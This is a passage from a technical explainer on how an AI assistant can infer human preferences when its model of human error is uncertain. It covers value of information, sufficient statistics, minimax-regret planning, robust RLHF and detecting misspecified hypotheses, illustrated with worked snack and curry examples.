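The gain in step 3 is the *expected value of partial perfect information*, a measure that medical researchers often use to decide what to study next. For an unknown number x, it is

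V(x) = E[max over a of E(U(a) | x)] − max over a of E(U(a)),

where U(a) is the value of action a. The first term is the average result if the assistant learns x and then picks the best action. The second is the result of picking the best action without learning x. *Value of Information* (2017) credits the underlying idea to a 1961 book by Raiffa and Schlaifer.

Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, explain why the inputs that most affect a prediction may not be the ones that most affect a decision. Switzerland had to choose among three underground sites for nuclear waste. An uncertain geological factor might greatly change the estimated risk that erosion will expose the waste without changing which site looks best. Another factor might affect the risk less but change which site looks best, so it would deserve more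 study.

In the biscuit example, the person has chosen a biscuit now over cake in three steps, and the assistant must hand over one of the two immediately. Suppose β is 2 and the assistant initially thought γ was equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5.

1. The person had a 43% chance of taking the biscuit if γ is 0.9 and an 82% chance if it is 0.5. The choice therefore lowers the probability that γ is 0.9 from 50% to about 35%.
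2. The cake is worth 0.75 on average if γ is 0.9 and 1.68 if γ is 0.5. The overall average is 1.36, so the assistant hands over the cake.
3. If the assistant learned that γ was 0.9, it would hand over the biscuit instead and gain 0.25. If it learned that γ was 0.5, it would still hand over the cake. Learning γ is therefore worth 0.35 × 0.25, or about 0.09.

Now suppose the assistant knows that γ is 0.9 but not whether β is 1.5 or 4. The cake is worth 0.92 in the first case and 0.52 in the second. The biscuit is better either way, so learning β would not improve the assistant's decision.

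No evidence about the same number can be worth more than these figures. A questionnaire that identified the person's γ correctly 90% of the time would be worth 0.03. One that was right 80% of the time would be worth nothing, because the assistant would hand over the cake whatever the answer.

The *Review of Methods for the Analysis of the Expected Value of Information* (2015) warns that the probability of a number changing a decision can greatly overstate how sensitive the decision is to that number. If γ is equally likely beforehand to be 0.9 or 0.82, the assistant hands over the biscuit, and there is a 54% chance that learning γ would change its choice. But the cake is worth only 1.02 if γ is 0.82, so learning γ is worth just 0.01. When the alternatives were 0.9 and 0.5, the chance of a change was only 35%, but the information was worth eight times as much.

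The kind of decision matters too. In an earlier section, the assistant chose how much cake to cut, and any change in the expected θ changed the best amount.

| What the assistant learns | Value when choosing biscuit or cake | Value when choosing an amount of cake |
|---|---|---|
| Whether γ is 0.9 or 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Whether β is 1.5 or 4 | 0 | 0.02 |

*Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating* lists what tends to make a number worth learning: uncertainty about it, a strong influence on the outcome, and uncertainty about which option is best. All of these depend on what the assistant already believes. The assistant in the previous section that stopped offering cake was certain that γ was 0.9, so by its own calculation, learning γ was worth nothing. The procedure can reveal a mistake like that only if a developer supplies a realistic range of values.

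### Errors that matter only in combination

Checking one number at a time can miss errors that change the decision only when they occur together. Suppose a developer's best guess is that β is 4 and γ is 0.9, but β could be 2 and γ could be 0.8. The table shows the expected value of the cake after the person takes the biscuit.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 4 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| β = 2 | 0.75 | 1.10 |

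If both numbers are wrong, the assistant should hand over the cake. But changing either one alone leaves the biscuit as the better choice, so the developer might conclude that neither matters.

Calculating the value of information for each number separately can miss numbers that matter only in combination. If all four combinations of β and γ are equally likely beforehand, learning either one alone is worth nothing, but learning both is worth about 0.03. A developer should therefore also test groups of numbers, especially those that affect the same choice. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten numbers with two possible values each have 1,024 combinations. Nofshin and colleagues changed one assumption at a time in their robustness tests and acknowledge that several errors together could have a different effect.

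### When an average is enough

Economists who study taxes on cigarettes and sugary drinks have a similar problem. People may buy too much because they are impatient, misinformed or inattentive. A government can't model everyone's psychology, but it may not need to. *Sin Taxes*, an article from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, explains that the best tax is the average harm that marginal purchases do to the buyers, plus the average harm they do to others. Marginal purchases are those that a small tax increase would prevent. Economists call such a quantity a *sufficient statistic* because it is all the decision requires.

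A short argument shows why, for a drink that harms only the buyer:

1. A person overestimates the value of a drink by b. They buy it if the value they expect is at least the price plus the tax t.
2. For someone who only just buys it, the expected value equals the price plus t. The true value is lower by b, so the purchase creates a real benefit of t − b. (The tax itself is a transfer to the government, not a loss.)
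3. Raising the tax slightly prevents these purchases. This is an improvement if t is below the average b of the people at the margin, and does harm if t is above it. The best tax equals that average.

Suppose 60 of 100 people overestimate the drink's value by 2 but love it so much that they would buy it at any realistic price. The other 40 are close to the margin, and half of them overestimate its value by 0.5 and half by 0.1. The best tax is 0.3, the average error of those 40. The average error of all 100 people is 1.32, but a tax that high would prevent many purchases that are good for the buyer.

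This tax is the same whether people are impatient or misinformed, just as the app's decision was the same whether it was helping Ana or Ben. The average error at the margin is enough only for this decision. A ban would also affect the 60 people who love the drink, so a government considering one would need to know about their errors too. The rule also assumes that a pound is equally valuable to everyone. According to *Sin Taxes*, if benefits to poorer people count for more, the government must also consider how much of the tax they pay and how much they gain from making fewer mistakes.

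### Learning the parts that matter

Once a developer knows that a number matters, the assistant can try to learn it or look for evidence that doesn't depend on it. In the biscuit example, the assistant could let the person choose between a biscuit now and cake now. Neither option involves waiting, so γ has no effect on the choice. If the assistant starts out thinking γ is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, seeing this choice is worth 0.23 for deciding on the next snack, while learning γ exactly is worth only 0.09. The choice is worth more because it is direct evidence of how much the person likes cake.

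Sometimes watching a person's choices can't provide the missing evidence. As the first section explained, Biechy and colleagues proved that a person with a fixed distortion of memory can behave exactly like an accurate person in a different environment. They confirmed this in October 2026 by training standard classifiers to tell the two kinds of people apart using records of up to 800 choices. The classifiers were right 50% of the time, and so was the best possible rule. An observer who also saw the true outcomes could distinguish them.

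Biechy and colleagues' test from the first section, which forces an option to fail repeatedly, can detect confirmation bias but not every distortion of memory. For example, a bad meal has the same effect on a diner who forgets some good meals but always remembers bad ones correctly as it does on an accurate diner, so the test can't distinguish them. The paper leaves open which interventions would identify someone who sometimes remembers bad meals as good.

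They also tested a gentler method that lets the person choose freely and makes an option fail only when the person picks it. This method took 27 rounds instead of 16 to reliably tell the two kinds of people apart, but the unbiased people experienced about 10 forced failures instead of 16. Biechy and colleagues say that developers should never fabricate outcomes for real users, and recommend tests with consent, low stakes and evidence that people can verify. If no acceptable test exists, the assistant has to choose an action that works reasonably well whichever model is right.

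Asking a well-chosen question is often easier. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026) studies a robot that learns from demonstrations by people who can't pay attention to everything at once. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may carefully avoid the laptop but forget about the distance to other people. A robot using a standard Boltzmann model would infer that the person doesn't care about that distance.

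The robot first uses an earlier method to sort the task's features into those the person taught well, those they neglected and those that are irrelevant. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its conclusions about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have almost no value. It then shows the person pairs of movements and asks them to choose one from each, picking the pairs that should reveal the most. Because the robot is most uncertain about the neglected features, most of its questions are about them. It can also tell the person which feature to concentrate on, which makes their answers fit its human model better.

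In simulations, this robot earned an average reward 13% higher after five questions than a standard method that kept all the conclusions from the demonstrations. Another robot that also focused its questions on the neglected features but kept the misleading conclusions learned more slowly, so correcting the robot's beliefs mattered as well as choosing better questions.

Merker and colleagues then tested the method with 12 people, who answered ten questions for each task. Both the corrected beliefs and the explanations significantly improved what the robot learned, and the two worked better together. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But the researchers told the robot which features the demonstrations had neglected, so they didn't test whether it could identify those features itself. In the simulations, a robot that wrongly classified a well-taught feature as neglected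 discarded good information and started off worse.

Explanations can also narrow people's attention too much. In simulations with one neglected feature, the robot's performance peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others. One participant was also unsure how much weight to give the feature. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but they haven't tested this. Their robot also picks the question expected to reveal the most about the person's preferences, even if no answer could change its route. Choosing questions by the expected value of the information would avoid wasting the person's time on such questions.

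## Choosing actions when the right human model is unknown

An assistant often has to act before it can learn which human model is right. In the biscuit example, it must hand over a biscuit or cake without knowing whether the person's γ is 0.9 or 0.5.

| Choice | Value if γ = 0.9 | Value if γ = 0.5 | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biscuit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Cake | 0.75 | 1.68 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

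An assistant that averages over the two models hands over the cake unless it is more than 73% sure that γ is 0.9. One that maximizes the lowest value hands over the biscuit. One that minimizes the largest regret hands over the cake, because wrongly withholding cake would lose more than wrongly giving it. It could do better by choosing at random, with a 27% chance of handing over the biscuit, which would make its average regret 0.18 under either model.

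If γ really is 0.9, the cautious assistant loses 0.25 by handing over the cake, whereas one that assumed 0.9 would have chosen the biscuit. The choice also depends on which models the developer lists. If the list is 0.9 and 0.82, the cake is worth at most 1.02, so minimizing the largest regret favours the biscuit. If the true γ is 0.5, choosing the biscuit loses 0.68, although the assistant calculated a maximum loss of 0.02.

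### Averaging over possible biases

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2023) studies an assistant that does not initially know what a person wants or how they are biased. It gives advice, and the person decides what to do. In the paper's human model, the person first picks an action by the Boltzmann formula, using their own, possibly biased, view of the problem. They then switch to the advised action with a probability that increases the more they prefer it to their first choice. A biased person may turn down good advice, so the assistant has to work out which advice they would accept.

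It plans like this:

1. The assistant keeps a belief about which combination of preferences and biases the person has, and updates it after each reaction.
2. It draws one combination at random from this belief and simulates how such a person would react to a series of suggestions. It credits each suggestion with the reward this person would get.
3. It repeats this hundreds of thousands of times with new draws, concentrating on suggestions that have done well so far.
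4. It makes the suggestion with the highest average reward.

This average includes the value of learning about the person. When a simulated person refuses a suggestion, the assistant plans its next suggestion for the kinds of people who would have refused. A suggestion therefore helps the assistant choose later ones if different kinds of people would react to it differently.

In one test, simulated people planned a day trip from 100 sights. About half had an anchoring bias and refused to consider anything more than 500 metres from their current route. According to an appendix to *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, the assistant could tell with 95% accuracy after two interactions whether a person had this bias. Versions that assumed everyone or no one had it did significantly worse after 11 interactions. Before that, the bias hardly mattered, because interesting sights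 nearby were good suggestions for everyone. The assistant also assumed a β of 2 for people whose β ranged from 1 to 4, and this did not affect the quality of its help.

In the other test, people managed stocks of three products and tended to overestimate or underestimate demand.

| Help the person receives | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| A program watches, infers preferences and bias, then takes over | 165.6 |
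| Advice that assumes pessimism | 173.3 |
| Advice that assumes no bias | 175.5 |
| Advice that assumes optimism | 179.9 |
| Advice that infers the bias | 185.5 |
| A program that knows the true reward function acts alone | 187.6 |

Inferring the bias added 6 to 12 points, but even a program that gave advice based on the wrong bias did better than one that took over. De Peuter and Kaski explain that people can ignore bad advice, much as the person in the off-switch game can block a bad action. This protection disappears if a bias makes people follow bad advice.

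Planning each day trip took about ten hours of processor time. The tests also favoured averaging, because the assistant's initial beliefs nearly matched the distribution De Peuter and Kaski drew the simulated people from. They did not test the assistant with anyone whose bias was missing from its list.

### Planning for the worst case

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) points out that an assistant that plans with its average reward function ignores how uncertain it is. Its robot instead samples several reward functions from its beliefs and takes the route with the highest worst-case total reward across them. A stricter version picks the worst reward function separately at each step. If a route earns 1 and then −1 under one reward function, and −1 and then 1 under another, the route is worth 0 under the first rule and −2 under the stricter one.

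Maximizing the lowest value often makes a policy too cautious, according to *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020). It also depends on the absolute level of the values under each model, which the assistant can't infer from behaviour. If both snacks' values were higher by 1 when γ is 0.9, the person would make the same choices. But the cake's lowest value would become 1.68 while the biscuit's stayed at 1, so the assistant would switch to the cake. Regret is unaffected because it compares the snacks under the same model, so the extra 1 cancels.

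*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) applies the regret rule to a whole set of reward functions. The assistant finds each policy's largest possible loss under any of these functions, then chooses the policy whose largest loss is smallest. The assistant doesn't need to know how probable each reward function is, and its loss stays within this limit as long as the true function is in the set.

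Regret depends on the scale of the rewards. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that multiplying a reward function by 10 multiplies regret by 10 without changing the best policy. A wrong β, which rescales the inferred rewards, can therefore change which policy minimizes the maximum regret. The paper instead measures the share of the attainable value that a policy loses. With only two snacks, choosing the wrong one always loses everything at stake, so the assistant can guarantee no better than tossing a fair coin and losing half on average. The paper proves that no policy can guarantee losing less than half if the assistant cannot learn about the true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann rely on a similar result for an observer who assumes nothing about how people plan. An assistant therefore has to rule out some reward functions before planning for the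 worst case can help much.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, add that the largest regret is infinite for every policy unless the developer limits the size of the rewards, and that even then it is usually hard to compute. They prefer averaging, but show that a prior that looks neutral may favour some policies. Suppose Nora can eat at home or walk to a street with two restaurants, and the assistant thinks each of the three meals is equally likely to be worth anything between −1 and 1. It starts out 67% sure that she should go out, only because two of the three meals are there. Lazzati and Metelli propose priors that don't favour any policy, but such a prior is still an assumption about the person, which averaging requires.

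### Assuming only how much people lose

A developer can rule out reward functions without a formula for how people make mistakes. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, need only a limit εₖ on how far each demonstrator k falls short of the best policy. They keep every reward function R for which

(best possible reward under R) − (reward of demonstrator k under R) ≤ εₖ for every k.

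Suppose a job involves three yes-or-no choices, each right answer is worth 1, and three people each get a different choice wrong. If the developer knows that nobody loses more than 1, only the true answer key, out of eight possible keys, fits all three people, even though none of them got everything right. If the developer allows each person to lose up to 2, five keys fit, including the one with every answer reversed. If the developer allows no loss, no key fits.

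Kim and colleagues prove two recovery guarantees that hold only if the stated limits are true. They ask how much the truly best policy could appear to lose under any reward function still in the set.

- If some demonstrator or mixture of demonstrators is close to optimal, the apparent loss is at most the distance between their behaviour and the best policy's, plus their stated limit. The distance is the total difference in how often they take each action in each state.
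- The apparent loss can also be small when every demonstrator is poor. The demonstrators must then expose every seriously wrong reward function between them. One of them exposes it if their limit is nearly tight under some correct reward function, and the wrong one gives the best policy an even larger advantage over them.

They also prove that standard methods can stay wrong where this one succeeds. Suppose ten people show a robot which of two routes to take, and each route is worth between 0 and 1. One person takes the better route 99% of the time and has a limit of 0.01. The other nine always take the worse route and have a limit of 1, which rules out nothing. The first person's limit alone keeps the robot from overrating the worse route by more than about 0.01.

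A Boltzmann method fits all ten people at once. Suppose β is 5 for the careful person and 1 for the others, and the rewards add up to 1. The method then infers that the worse route is better by 0.27. With 19 careless people, it infers a difference of 1, the largest possible. Setting β near zero for the careless people would prevent the mistake here, but for any fixed positive values of β, enough careless people can cause it. Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for a method that learns from rankings of demonstrators.

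One test of the method used a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the apparent loss of the best policy fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. In another test, with a small language model, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. The learned scores were higher for the correct answer than for a nearly correct one 75% of the time, compared with an average of 32% for the maximum entropy method.

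The method requires developers to choose limits instead of β, and they may not know the right limits either. Limits that are too strict can exclude the true reward function, while loose ones leave many reward functions possible, including one that assigns everything the same value. Kim and colleagues therefore pick the reward function under which the demonstrators most outperform a policy known to be bad.

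### Training chatbots for the smallest worst-case regret

A chatbot's reward model may contain rater errors that nobody has identified. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume only that the average true rewards for all possible answers to a prompt differ from the learned ones by at most δ in total. They then look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

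Suppose three answers have learned rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and δ is 2.

| Policy | Chance of each answer | Reward if the learned rewards are right | Lowest possible reward | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the learned rewards | 100%, 0%, 0% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximizes the lowest reward | 50%, 50%, 0% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Minimizes the largest regret | 75%, 25%, 0% | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

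The two best answers' scores differ by 1, and as long as δ is below that gap, all three policies always give the first answer. When δ is 1.1, the policy that maximizes the lowest reward already splits its answers evenly, while the regret policy gives the second answer only 5% of the time. The regret policy hedges gradually because its choices depend on which answer scored higher. Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove that if the reward model ranks the answers correctly, the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the policy that maximizes the lowest reward.

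A chatbot has far too many possible answers to list, so the method estimates the correction from a sample. During training, the method adds a bonus to answers that score well but that the chatbot rarely gives. It also increases δ as the chatbot moves away from its starting policy, because the reward model is less reliable farther from that policy.

The experiment used a chatbot with half a billion parameters and measured its improvement with a separate, larger reward model. At its best point, the regret method improved the score by 1.43, compared with 0.79 for the method that maximizes the lowest reward. GRPO and PPO, two standard training methods, reached 1.27 and 1.20. But a simpler version of the regret method reached only 1.17, so the details of the bonus and of δ matter.

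No people judged the answers, and the researchers used a stronger reward model to choose δ. A developer without one would have to guess. The chatbot gives worse answers more often than it should if δ is too large, and the guarantee fails if δ is too small. If the true rewards in the example are 0, 2 and 3, the reverse of the learned order, the regret policy loses 2.5, more than three times the 0.75 it was supposed to risk.

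### Noticing that no available preference fits

An assistant may be able to tell that none of the hypotheses it considers is correct. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have a robot learn β together with the person's preferences. They fix the overall strength of the preferences because the robot couldn't otherwise separate it from β. If every preference the robot considers fits the person's behaviour only with a very low β, the person probably wants something the robot hasn't considered.

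Suppose Nora can order a mild, a medium or a hot curry. Her assistant considers only heat, and assumes that each step up in heat makes a curry worth either 1 more or 1 less to her. It thinks β is equally likely to be 0 or 2. Nora orders the medium curry five times because the other two contain nuts. Whether she likes or dislikes heat, the chance of each order is 12% if β is 2 and 33% if β is 0. After five orders, the odds that β is 0 are about 185 to one. The assistant has learned nothing about her taste for heat, but it has good evidence that heat doesn't explain her orders.

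Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot in this position could stop and ask, or ignore the input and carry on. It could also average its beliefs over β, so that behaviour it can't explain hardly changes its plans.

They also adapted the idea to a robot arm that people correct by pushing it. The robot compares each push with the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the features in its model. If the person pushed much harder than necessary, they were probably trying to change something else, so the robot learns less from the push. In one example, the robot's model included only a cup's distance from the table, but the person was trying to keep the cup upright. With a fixed β, the robot wrongly learned a preference about the cup's distance from the table and moved back and forth. With an estimated β, it learned much less from the pushes and moved smoothly, though it still didn't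 learn to keep the cup upright.

This caution can also slow learning when the preferences the robot considers include the right one. When a person gave a slightly clumsy demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot still identified the right preference but was less sure of it than after a perfect demonstration.

The method can also miss a preference that isn't on the robot's list. If the nuts were in the mild and medium curries, Nora would order the hot one every time, and her assistant would conclude that she loves heat and chooses carefully. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot can mistake a missing preference for slight noise, especially if it considers many possible preferences. More varied input, such as Nora's order at a restaurant where only the hot curry contains nuts, could reveal the mistake.
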